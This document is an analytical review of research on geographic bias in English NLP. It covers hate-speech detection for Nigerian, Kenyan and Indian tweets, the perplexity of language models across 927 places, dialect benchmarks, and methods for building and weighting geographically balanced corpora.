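The NaijaHate results for XLM-T show the effect of changing only the training data while keeping the model and test tweets fixed. Average precision on the random sample was 22.5 percent after training on 4,012 labelled NaijaHate tweets, compared with 0.6 percent after training on American posts. This is a better test than comparing India with Kenya, which doesn't isolate the effect of geography because the targets, annotators, languages and rates of hate speech all differ.

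The tweets' Nigerian origin does not explain the whole gain. HERDPhobia and HSCodeMix are also Nigerian, but training on them brought the score to only 3.3 and 1.9 percent. NaijaHate covers more targets than HERDPhobia, and the same annotators labeled its training tweets and the test tweets under the same rules.

The choice of training tweets also mattered. Besides searching for keywords, the team used active learning. They trained a model, had it pick out tweets that were likely to be hateful, labelled some of those, and repeated the process 25 times. Most of the hateful tweets found this way contained none of the keywords. Training on these more varied tweets gave better scores than training on a keyword sample of the same size and with the same mix of labels. Muhammad and colleagues consider active learning unsuitable for hate speech in under-resourced African languages. When they reused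 tweets from NaijaHate, they relabelled those marked as hateful or offensive.

XLM-T and NaijaXLM-T have the same design, were trained on the same number of tweets in this stage of pretraining, and were fine-tuned on the same labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of the unlabelled text. Pretraining on Nigerian tweets raised the average precision from 22.5 to 33.1 percent. But XLM-T was pretrained on tweets in many languages, so the gain may come from more English text in general rather than from Nigerian English. BERTweet's score of 34.0 percent supports that interpretation, though the researchers note that BERTweet may have been trained on some Nigerian tweets.

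A stronger test would train one detector on American tweets and another on Nigerian tweets, chosen in the same way and labelled under the same rules, and run both on tweets from each country. If each did better on tweets from its own country, the origin of the training data would be the most likely reason. HateDay has suitable test sets, but it evaluates the Nigerian detector only on Nigerian tweets.

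### The local advantage in later tests

In HateDay, a detector trained on NaijaHate scored 30.9 percent on Nigerian tweets, compared with 8.6 percent for Perspective. The reported margin of error for the NaijaHate detector is only 1.3 points, which seems too small for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets. The researchers also caution that they based HateDay's labelling rules partly on NaijaHate's, which may have favoured the NaijaHate detector.

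Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 audit of Twitter's moderation strengthens this doubt. They used 30,000 random tweets per country from the same day in 2022, but labelled them according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. Under these rules, 0.6 percent of tweets in India and a little under 0.2 percent in Nigeria were hateful, lower shares than in HateDay. This time Perspective had the highest average precision in Nigeria, at 5 percent, so the local detector must have scored no higher. Chance may have contributed because so few tweets were hateful, but the drop from 31 percent to at most 5 suggests that the local detector's advantage depends heavily on how annotators define hate speech.

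The best scores in the other countries were 28 percent in India, 10 percent in Kenya and 7 percent in the United States, so the detectors again did no better on American tweets than on Kenyan ones. Annotators agreed less often in Nigeria and Kenya than in India and the United States, so the African scores are less reliable.

The local detector can still help find people who post a lot of hate. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a field experiment in Nigeria that used the detector to choose participants. Users qualified if they had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that the detector scored above 0.9 for hate and that seemed to target an ethnic group. The researchers checked 50 of these users by hand, and about 80 percent had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The check doesn't show how many such users the detector missed.

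GPT-5.1, which the audit also tested, found much of the hate speech but wrongly flagged so many harmless tweets that it was unreliable. Its prompt contained the definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. The article reports these results by language, not by country, so they don't show how GPT-5.1 handles Nigerian or Kenyan English. Stronger models have come out since, and anyone could test them on HateDay's public country samples, although the models' training data may include the labels.

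### Abuse left up and ordinary speech flagged

The 2026 audit also recorded which tweets had disappeared by February 2023, five months after people posted them. The counts include tweets that users deleted themselves.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 32 | 19% |
| United States | 52 | 8 | 15% |
| Kenya | 59 | 6 | 10% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 4 | 8% |

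The differences between countries could be due to chance. Across all four, hateful tweets disappeared 5.5 percentage points more often than other tweets, mostly because of India. In the other three, the difference was 1.3 points, which could also be due to chance.

These rates also suggest roughly how much deleted tweets distort the survey of English datasets. If hateful tweets in those datasets had disappeared at the same rates, the ratio of American to Nigerian tweets would be only about 8 percent lower among the remaining tweets. The loss over several years could be larger.

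Removing every tweet that a detector flags would take down a lot of ordinary speech. The model trained on American posts gave very high scores to Nigerian tweets containing the Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one of the words is spelled like an American slur for Jews. In HateDay, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a typical sample were offensive but not hateful. In the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted someone else's hateful remarks.

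### How much human review it would take

Both teams conclude that people should check what the detectors flag. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators could catch 60 percent of the hate speech on Nigerian Twitter by reviewing the 1 percent of tweets that the detector scores highest. At 920,000 tweets a day, that means reading 9,200. About 900 of these would be hateful, so automatically removing all 9,200 would take down roughly nine harmless or merely offensive tweets for every hateful one. Catching 76 percent would require reviewing a tenth of all tweets, or 92,000 a day.

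The 2026 audit assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour and that three moderators read each tweet. On those assumptions, meeting the 60 percent target would take about 35 moderators working eight-hour days, and meeting the 76 percent target would take about 345. The estimates hold only if the detector ranks tweets as well as it did under NaijaHate's own labelling rules.

HateDay's estimates are less favourable. Reviewing 1 percent of tweets would catch only 20 to 40 percent of hate speech in most of the languages and countries. Catching more than 80 percent would require reviewing at least a tenth of all tweets, which is 19,300 a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English as a whole. The Kenyan figure probably counts only tweets from users whose profile location placed them in Kenya, so the actual workload would be larger.

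Moderators can reduce harm faster by starting with tweets that many people see. In the audit, two thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11 percent of them received 80 percent of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing high-scoring, popular tweets first could prevent 80 percent of the engagement with hateful English tweets, at a cost of about 1.3 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

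A single moderation queue for all English tweets could still leave some countries with little protection. Even the most widely read hateful tweets in Kenya would have to compete for review with American tweets that may have much larger audiences. The platform reports its moderator numbers by language, so outsiders can't tell how many of its English-language moderators would recognise a Nigerian or Kenyan insult. Separate queues for each country would keep tweets with smaller audiences from being passed over, but the platform would have to know where users live and employ moderators who know each country.

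## How well language models fit English from 927 places

Many of the detectors tested on Nigerian and Indian tweets began as general pretrained language models. If such a model predicts Indian English badly, a detector built on it may start at a disadvantage. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) compares how well six models predict English tweets from around the world. The models did best on tweets from North America and the United Kingdom and worst on tweets from India and Southeast Asia. The researchers couldn't see where the models' training text came from, so the cause is still unknown. Models that predict a region's English poorly also don't always perform poorly on tasks.

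### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity measures how badly it predicted the words that actually came. For a text of N words, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model is given "She" and must predict the rest of "She took the bus" one word at a time. It gives "took" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "bus" 1/4. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 8 × 2 × 4 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

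If "matatu", the Kenyan word for a shared minibus, replaces "bus" and the model gives it a probability of 1/256, the product is 8 × 2 × 256 = 4,096. The perplexity is then 16, four times as high as with "bus". A lower perplexity means a better fit. Real models predict pieces of words instead of whole words, but the calculation is the same.

### One tweet for each of 250 words

Dunn and colleagues used English tweets located within 25 kilometres of an airport. They give the number of places as 927 in most of the paper and 974 in some analyses. The places are in 130 countries.

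The researchers built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "people", "school" and "food", to keep topics similar across places. Otherwise, a difference in perplexity might only reflect the topic, for example if Indian tweets were mostly about cricket and American ones mostly about basketball. The 86,186 samples average 3,910 words each. Collecting by place also made the data much less American than the corpora described earlier. About 13 percent of the samples come from North America, 16 percent from South Asia and 12 percent from Oceania.

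The method matches topics only partly. The 250 chosen words make up about 6 percent of a sample, and the other 94 percent can differ freely. Even a tweet containing "team", one of the chosen words, could be about the Mumbai Indians or the Dallas Cowboys. The people who geotag their tweets are also an unusual minority.

The researchers scored the samples with three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Facebook, and three sizes of BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. OPT's training text was English, while BLOOM's covered 46 languages. The models have between 350 million and about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers standardised each model's perplexities so that 0 is the average of all samples and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

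### Which countries fit best

The table shows the average scores for some of the countries. Negative scores mean a better fit than average.

| Country | OPT (2.7 billion parameters) | BLOOM (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| New Zealand | −0.20 | −0.46 |
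| South Africa | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Dunn and colleagues also sorted the countries into bands by their BLOOM scores. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Mexico are in the best band, New Zealand is one band lower, and Australia is two bands lower. The difference between Australia and New Zealand may not mean much, since OPT fits Australia very slightly better than New Zealand. Wong found that ordinary text classifiers were ineffective at separating the English of different countries' Reddit communities, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

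BLOOM also fits English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia better than Australian ones. Tourists and foreign residents probably write many of the English tweets in those countries, so the score for Mongolia may reflect how well BLOOM fits their English.

In some countries, scores vary widely from place to place. The average scores of 26 British places had a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 1.29 for 54 Indian places and 1.96 for 25 Indonesian ones. Nigeria was among the most uniform countries, at 0.27 across 11 places. Some of this variation may be noise, because a place with few samples has a less reliable average. Ireland has a good national average but a standard deviation of 1.16 across 13 places, so one or two outliers may be responsible.

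The pattern doesn't depend on which tweets the researchers happened to collect. They compared samples from two periods for the 153 places with the most samples. The scores differed significantly in five places for OPT and four for BLOOM, fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance alone.

Larger models showed much the same pattern as smaller ones, and only the smallest BLOOM model differed from the rest. Scores from the three OPT models correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.99, and correlations between OPT and BLOOM models were mostly in the upper 0.80s.

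These correlations don't show whether the gap between countries stays the same size, because standardising removes that information. Suppose a small model has a perplexity of 40 on American tweets and 80 on Indian ones, while a larger model has 20 and 30. The gap has shrunk from 40 to 10, but if perplexities for the other countries changed in proportion, the standardised scores would be identical. Larger models could therefore fit Indian English much better than smaller ones do, even if India still ranked near the bottom.

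### Population, wealth and history

Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well the models fit a country's English and the country's population or income per person. The models also didn't fit English better in places with more international air travel. The researchers conclude that the skew is real but unpredictable.

That conclusion seems too strong. A country's total population is a poor measure of how much English its people write, since it puts China far ahead of the United Kingdom. The researchers also examined these factors one at a time and didn't test the number of English speakers or the amount of English text each country puts online.

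The history of English in a country explains much of how well the models fit its English. The linguist Braj Kachru divided countries into an inner circle, where settlers brought English, an outer circle, where it arrived through colonial rule, and an expanding circle, where people learn it as an international language. The paper gives scores for 21 countries in these circles. The six inner-circle countries all fit better than the overall average, with average scores of −0.6 with OPT and −0.7 with BLOOM. The eight outer-circle countries all fit worse, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.7.

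The seven expanding-circle countries average 0.2 and 0.1, better than the outer circle, so fit does not follow the order of the circles. People in the Netherlands or South Korea mostly learn English from textbooks and foreign media, so their English may be closer to the American and British text that models were trained on. In India and Malaysia, many people use English with one another every day and have developed their own vocabulary and grammar. If so, how well models fit a country's English depends on how much it differs from American and British English as well as on how much of it is online.

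### Does a poor fit mean scarce training data?

Dunn and colleagues treat their scores as an indirect sign of where the training text came from. They expect differences between models to come from the training data because the two model families have similar designs. But both families show nearly the same geographic pattern, which their training data could produce in several ways.

The amount of text cannot by itself explain why language models fit English from Nigeria better than English from India. India has about three times as many people on X and supplied more authors to the English hate-speech datasets, yet Nigeria's scores are close to average, while India's are more than a standard deviation worse. Scarcity of text may still contribute to the poor fit.

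Local names may explain part of the gap in perplexity between places. A tweet about traffic in Pimpri-Chinchwad, a city next to Pune, may be in standard English and still have high perplexity if the name was rare in the model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity can't separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of local people and places. Replacing every name with a placeholder and scoring the tweets again would show how much of the gap comes from names.

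Mixing languages may also explain why the models fit some countries poorly. Two language-identification programs selected the English tweets, which must have removed the most heavily mixed ones, but a tweet with two or three Hindi words could easily pass. Pham and colleagues found that such programs rejected more tweets from New Delhi and Manila than from Accra, Ghana. Consistent with this, the models fit India and the Philippines much worse than Nigeria, whose tweets may resemble Ghana's. BLOOM's training data included Hindi and other Indian languages, yet it fits India no better than OPT does. This is only weak evidence against the language-mixing explanation, because Indians often write Hindi in Latin letters on Twitter, while most published Hindi text uses its own script.

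Indian tweets may also be harder to predict because they are more varied. A country where people with dozens of first languages write English will produce a wider range of sentences than the American Midwest, so even a model trained on plenty of Indian text would have a higher perplexity on Indian tweets. Repetitive posts lower perplexity. If automated job advertisements made up many of the geotagged tweets in an American city, the model's perplexity on that city would fall even if it predicted residents' own posts no better.

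Training small models on equal amounts of text from each country would separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of varied language. If such a model predicted Indian tweets as well as American ones, scarce data would be the likely cause of India's poor scores. Any remaining gap would measure how much harder Indian tweets are to predict.

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) make a narrower but more controlled comparison. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six collections of text used to train language models. American forms were more common in all six. In C4, a large collection of web pages, 75 percent of the spellings and 67 percent of the vocabulary were American.

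They then wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the American or British form and measured how well ten open models predicted each sentence. For each model, they compared only pairs in which it splits both sentences into the same number of pieces, so longer words couldn't explain the result. All ten models assigned the British version a lower probability. Names, topics and language mixing can't explain this either, because the rest of the sentence was the same.

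This supports the idea that imbalance in the training text carries over into the model. But every collection and every model was skewed in the same direction, so the study can't show whether a more balanced collection would remove the preference. British spelling can't explain India's position, since British tweets fit almost as well as American ones.

### Fit and accuracy

Dunn and colleagues didn't test whether their models perform worse on tasks in the countries with a poor fit. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, come closer by measuring perplexity and accuracy on the same questions. They rewrote the questions of three multiple-choice tests, leaving the answers unchanged, with a program that adapts American English to the grammar of other varieties. For example, it can change "She is always studying" to "She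 always studying".

| Test | Grammar of the questions | Perplexity | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | American | 399 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| | Indian | 2,168 | 85.4% | 81.2% |
| | Singaporean | 5,110 | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| SciQ (science exams) | American | 47 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| | Indian | 493 | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| | Singaporean | 1,196 | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic and general subjects) | American | 79 | 71.5% | 61.3% |
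| | Indian | 439 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| | Singaporean | 959 | 68.7% | 58.5% |

Perplexity rose to between 5 and 25 times its original level, while accuracy fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Singaporean grammar had the higher perplexity and the lower accuracy on every test. A lack of local knowledge can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the rewritten questions ask about the same facts. However, a separate model measured the perplexity, so the study doesn't show that a model is less accurate on the questions where its own perplexity is highest.

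Pan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure. Of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in American English, it got 9 percent wrong when they were rewritten with Indian English grammar. But because the model had answered all of these questions correctly, its score on them could not rise. Its overall loss was less than 3 points, so it must also have gone from wrong to right on about 4 percent of all questions. Rewording the questions within American English would change some answers too, and the share that changed would be a fairer baseline.

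The program that rewrites the questions also uses uncommon grammar more often than Indian speakers do, and some of the results are hard for anyone to understand, such as "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". These flaws could exaggerate the loss. However, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on a program's imitation of it.

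### Sentiment and sarcasm in three countries

For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews from cities in Australia, India and the United Kingdom, and comments from Reddit forums about the three countries. For each country, one native speaker labelled every text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The researchers then fine-tuned nine models on each country's texts and tested them on other texts from the same country. The table gives F1-scores averaged over the two labels and all nine models.

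| Task | Australia | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on the Indian texts in every task, as one would expect from India's poor fit. The Indian training set was the largest of the three, so a lack of labelled examples can't be the reason. Careless labelling is also an unlikely reason, because when a second person in each country labelled 50 texts, agreement was slightly higher for India than for Australia. Fit doesn't predict the order of the other two countries, though. British tweets fit better than Australian ones, but the models did at least as well on the Australian texts.

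Some of India's disadvantage probably comes from the texts themselves. The Indian reviews averaged 44 words, compared with 64 for Australia and 72 for the United Kingdom. The Indian Reddit comments were shorter too, so the Indian texts contained fewer clues. Sarcasm was also rarer in the Indian comments (13 percent, compared with 42 percent in the Australian ones), which tends to lower an F1-score.

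The averages also include some models that did badly everywhere. The best model, Mistral-Small, averaged 0.91 on the reviews across the three countries, so it must have scored at least 0.73 on the Indian ones.

Srirag and colleagues counted 97 features of Indian English in 90 Indian texts that this model had misclassified, but only 9 dialect features in 70 misclassified Australian texts. This might suggest that Indian English grammar caused the errors, but they didn't count the features in correctly classified texts, which may contain just as many. The misclassified Indian texts contained only 8 instances of language mixing, so mixing probably wasn't the main problem in this dataset.

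Training on another country's texts made little difference to Mistral-Small's sentiment scores but clearly lowered its sarcasm scores. A complaint about slow service is recognisable in most kinds of English, while sarcasm often depends on local politics or celebrities. A team with little money for local labels would therefore gain more from labelling sarcasm than sentiment.

The slang test by Dilsiz and colleagues remains an exception. Small models chose the right expression more often for Indian English than for Australian English, but the test has only 64 Indian expressions, compared with 313 Australian ones. When the models had to fill the blank without options, they were right only about 2 or 3 percent of the time for either country.

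### Newer models

OPT and BLOOM date from 2022 and are small by 2026 standards. Repeating the 927-place test on the leading commercial models would be hard because their services generally don't show the probability the model assigns to a text the user submits. Researchers have mostly tested newer models on tasks instead.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. They had a language model rewrite six tests in 18 regional dialects, such as Australian, New Zealand and Irish English, and in 20 kinds of learner English. The dialects don't include Indian or Nigerian English. On average, accuracy in the dialects was 1.3 points lower on tests of knowledge and 4.7 points lower on tests of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 96.1 to 94.0 percent on school mathematics problems.

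The paper also reports losses of up to 46.3 points for learner English, but these come from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91 percent to about 45 percent, which is worse than guessing. Unfamiliar English alone would have left the score near 50 percent, so the rewriting probably damaged the questions. A second language model had checked that each rewritten sentence kept its meaning, but human reviewers found that about one in six of the approved sentences they sampled had changed in meaning.

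*Trans-EnV* partly attributes differences in model performance between dialects to the amount of training text, because models did better on Australian English than on Irish English, which has fewer speakers. But in the 927-place study, Irish tweets fit better than Australian ones. The two studies measure different things, since *Trans-EnV*'s rewritten questions contain the grammar most typical of traditional Irish speech, which people in Dublin may rarely use in a tweet. A model can therefore do badly on a test of Irish English and still handle most of what Irish people post.

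*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) similarly criticizes most tests of dialect bias for using artificial text or text without its context. The study instead tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from real conversations. Nobody appears to have done the same for Indian or Nigerian English with the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer models still write American English by default. Nayeem and Rafiei classified 79 percent of GPT-4o's answers to factual questions as American. When they asked for British English, the figure dropped to 45 percent. Their classifier is about 93 percent accurate on news articles, so some of the remaining American answers may be misclassified, but probably not most. Someone in Lagos or Delhi who learned British conventions at school would have to ask for them and might still get American ones.

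A model that fits a country's English well may still lack facts about the country. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asks eight models for statistics about Nigeria in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, answered 17 of 100 questions correctly in English and 14 in Pidgin. The small drop suggests that Pidgin was a minor obstacle and that the model lacked most of the facts. It got only 7 right in Hausa and 2 each in Igbo and Yoruba, so language mattered much more there.

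Statistics are hard to recall for any country, so 17 percent doesn't by itself show that the model is less accurate about Nigeria than about Canada. *NaijaFacts* also tested two small models that developers had adapted for Nigerian use, which did far worse than the large ones. Training on more Nigerian text can improve a model's fit to Nigerian English without teaching it the facts that Nigerians ask about.

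## Corpora built to be geographically balanced

A team can make a corpus that leans towards a few countries more balanced by collecting text from other places, deleting some of the surplus text, or giving scarce texts more weight. Jonathan Dunn and Benjamin Adams, two of the researchers behind the 927-place study, have tried the first two methods on a very large scale. Their collections are more balanced than the corpora described so far, but they still don't match the geographic distribution of the world's population or of its English speakers.

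### Tweets from 10,000 cities

For *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2019) searched for tweets within 50 kilometres of each of 10,000 cities, without keywords or a language filter. Between May 2017 and early 2019 they gathered 1.07 billion tweets. They removed about 250 million that were too short for their language-identification program, which left 4.14 billion words.

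| Region | Share of world population | Share of words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 1.0% | 5.1% | 5.1 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 19.9% | 3.5 |
| North America | 4.8% | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (without the far south) | 10.1% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 8.0% | 0.3 |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 2.3% | 0.1 |

In the poverty collection, North America supplied roughly 26 times as many tweets as Oceania. In this corpus, it supplies less than twice as many words as Oceania, although it has nearly five times as many people. A city-by-city search probably favours countries with many small towns on the list. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), which uses later data from the same project, reports 100 collection points in New Zealand, or about one for every 50,000 people. Ten thousand points spread evenly over the world's population would give one for every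 735,000 people.

The table covers text in every language, and English makes up only 37.4 percent of the words. Even if North Americans tweeted only in English, they would supply 23 percent of the English text (8.5 ÷ 37.4). The United States and Canada have roughly 22 percent of the world's English speakers, so the city search may have removed almost all of North America's excess in English. Oceania is still over-represented, since it has about 2 percent of the speakers and could supply up to 14 percent of the English text.

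The shares also change between rounds of collection. In a later set of 623 million tweets, again from 10,000 cities, North America supplied 4.0 percent, South Asia 4.8 percent and Oceania 4.0 percent (Dunn, Coupe and Adams, 2020, *Measuring Linguistic Diversity During COVID-19*).

Searching by place picks up tourists and aid workers along with residents. To measure the visitors' effect, Dunn and colleagues compared the mix of languages in each country's tweets from March to August 2020, when governments restricted travel, with the same months of 2019. The mix changed significantly in 70 of 157 countries, while chance alone would produce about eight. The researchers acknowledge that residents may also have switched languages during the pandemic, but the drop in visitors probably caused much of the change. Taking more tweets from New Zealand to balance a corpus would therefore bring in more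 tweets from tourists.

Few teams could repeat the city search today. At X's July 2026 price of half a cent per post, 1.07 billion tweets would cost about $5.3 million, and collecting them at 3 million posts a month would take nearly 30 years.

### Population-balanced web text

In *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, Dunn and Adams (2020) assigned web pages to countries by domain, such as .nz for New Zealand. They set a target for each country by multiplying its population by the proportion of people with internet access and by the language's share of the country's online text. A program then repeatedly deleted 1,000 words from the country furthest above its target, until the corpus shrank to about 2 billion words. It left at least 1 million words for every country that started with that many.

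So much online English comes from countries where few people speak it at home that a single English corpus would have contained little American or British text. The researchers therefore built one corpus for each of Kachru's three circles. The table compares the inner-circle corpus with rough population figures for its six countries.

| Country | Share of the six countries' population | Share of the corpus | Ratio |
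|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 24.5% | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 22.7% | 1.6 |
| Canada | 8% | 25.0% | 3.2 |
| Australia | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Ireland | 1% | 25.0% | 23 |
| New Zealand | 1% | 2.3% | 2.1 |

Ireland supplies slightly more text than the United States, and Australia supplies almost none, so this corpus is not population-balanced in any ordinary sense. Internet access is similar in all six countries, so adjusting for it can't explain the result. A shortage of American text can't explain it either, because the researchers also released a separate American corpus of 1,072 million words. The published algorithm should have cut Irish and Canadian text first and left the American text alone. The paper reports that four countries share the corpus equally but doesn't explain why.

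India supplies 39 percent of the outer-circle corpus. Singapore supplies 19 percent, more than twice the share from Nigeria, the only African country included. Dunn and Adams acknowledge that South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa remain under-represented, since deleting text from other countries does not add the text these regions never put online.

To test whether balancing matters, the researchers compared their corpora with the CoNLL 2017 collection, web text that another team had gathered without regard to country. They ranked the words in each corpus by frequency and calculated how closely each of their own rankings agreed with the CoNLL ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The inner-circle corpus scored 0.71 and the outer-circle corpus 0.61, which suggests that ordinary English web collections resemble American and British text more than Indian or Nigerian text.

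However, the scores don't measure the effect of balancing alone. Finnish and Greek also score 0.71, and about 97 percent or more of the text in each corpus comes from a single country, so balancing can hardly have changed them. Two web collections apparently differ this much just because different teams gathered and cleaned them.

A second test compared which words are used in similar ways in each collection. For each of 1,000 common words, the inner-circle corpus and the CoNLL collection shared only about three of the ten most similar words. The outer-circle corpus shared slightly more with CoNLL, the opposite of what we would expect from the frequency test. A random, unbalanced sample of the same web pages would be a better control. Neither test measured whether a model trained on the balanced text performs better for anyone.

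Collecting more web text in the same way made the raw data less balanced. *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) reports that the underlying collection grew from 16.6 billion to 423 billion words. Western Europe, which has 5.7 percent of the world's people, increased its share of the words from 14.5 to 33.6 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa had 14 times as many words as before, but its share fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. The larger collection is still more useful to someone who needs African text, but balancing it requires deleting more text from over-represented regions.

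### Equal numbers from seven cities

Pham and colleagues tested language filters on tweets from a much smaller corpus of 170,800 tweets, with 24,400 from each of the seven cities. The researchers preferred capitals for the Asian and African countries because tweets from smaller cities had seemed to show less local variation. That makes the corpus good for finding features of Ghanaian English but poor for estimating how common they are in Ghana.

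A tweet that fits several of the six categories goes into the one furthest from standard English, so a single word of Twi, a Ghanaian language, makes an otherwise standard tweet "mixed". Before the five students could help with the labelling, each had to match the researchers' labels closely on 100 tweets from Singapore, and all passed on the first attempt. The team has labelled 3,564 tweets, about 2 percent of the corpus. Each student labelled their share without a second opinion.

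The comparison of language filters used 350 tweets per city, which gave it a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. That is easily small enough to establish the gap between Manila and New York, but not langid.py's difference of about 3 points between Accra and Islamabad. If Ghana had supplied 1 percent of the 2,450 tweets, its results would have been based on about 25 tweets.

The labels describe the kind of English a tweet is written in, not its content, so a team would have to relabel the corpus to train a hate-speech detector on it.

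### Weights and effective sample size

When a team can't collect more text, it can count the scarce tweets more heavily. The weight for each tweet from a region is

weight = target share ÷ observed share

A region that supplies a share *o* of *n* tweets has *n* × *o* tweets. Weighting each of them by *t* ÷ *o* gives a total of *n* × *t*, the number the region would have at its target share *t*. When the target is the region's share of a reference population, the weight is 1 divided by the representation ratio.

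Weighting makes an average less precise, because a few tweets then have a large influence on it. If tweets are independent and all have variance σ², a weighted average has a variance of σ² × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)². An ordinary average of *m* tweets has a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tweets that would be just as precise:

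effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses this formula to describe how many observations a weighted analysis meaningfully includes. Doubling every weight leaves the result unchanged, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

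Suppose a region supplies 10 of 1,000 tweets, or 1 percent, and the target is 20 percent. Its tweets get a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20, and the others get 0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.808. Then:

sum of weights: 10 × 20 + 990 × 0.808 = 1,000

sum of squared weights: 10 × 400 + 990 × 0.653 = 4,646

effective sample size: 1,000² ÷ 4,646 = 215

The weighted corpus is as precise as 215 tweets sampled in the right proportions. The table compares weighting with other ways of reaching the same target. The margins of error assume that 30 percent of tweets everywhere express some attitude, and are rough for the smallest samples.

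| Method | Tweets from the region | Tweets from elsewhere | Effective sample size | Margin, whole corpus | Margin, region alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the original 1,000 tweets | 10 | 990 | 215 | 6 points | 28 points |
| Delete tweets from elsewhere | 10 | 40 | 50 | 13 points | 28 points |
| Draw 500 from each, then weight | 500 | 500 | 735 | 3 points | 4 points |
| Add 238 new tweets from the region | 248 | 990 | 1,238 | 3 points | 6 points |

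Dunn and Adams can delete data because they have hundreds of billions of words, but deletion would ruin a small labelled dataset. Weighting keeps more of the data but still provides almost no information about an under-represented region. A classifier that counts each of ten Kenyan tweets 20 times still can't learn a Kenyan insult that appears in none of them. Equal sampling, which DRAX aimed for, and fresh local collection both help, but they require finding and labelling hundreds more tweets from the region.

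Weighting can make predictions worse. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) tested weighting on 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 American counties. They weighted users by estimated age, gender, income and education to match the census, then used the language of the tweets to predict heart disease, suicide, life satisfaction and general health. Standard weighting brought no improvement and often reduced accuracy, partly because some groups contained very few users. They then corrected for sparse groups, for example by merging them, and for errors in the estimated demographics. With these corrections, their predictions were on average 17.8 percent better than the unweighted ones. A team could merge countries in the same way, but a merged weight for Kenya and Nigeria would hide any difference between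 them.

### Misplaced and silent users

All these methods depend on accurate locations. Suppose two of the ten tweets from the scarce region come from Americans whom a geocoder misplaced. Those two tweets make up 0.2 percent of the original corpus but 4 percent of the weighted one. Equal sampling would carry over the same proportion of misplaced tweets. A new collection of geotagged tweets would avoid errors in reading profiles, but it would over-represent visitors and the kinds of people who geotag.

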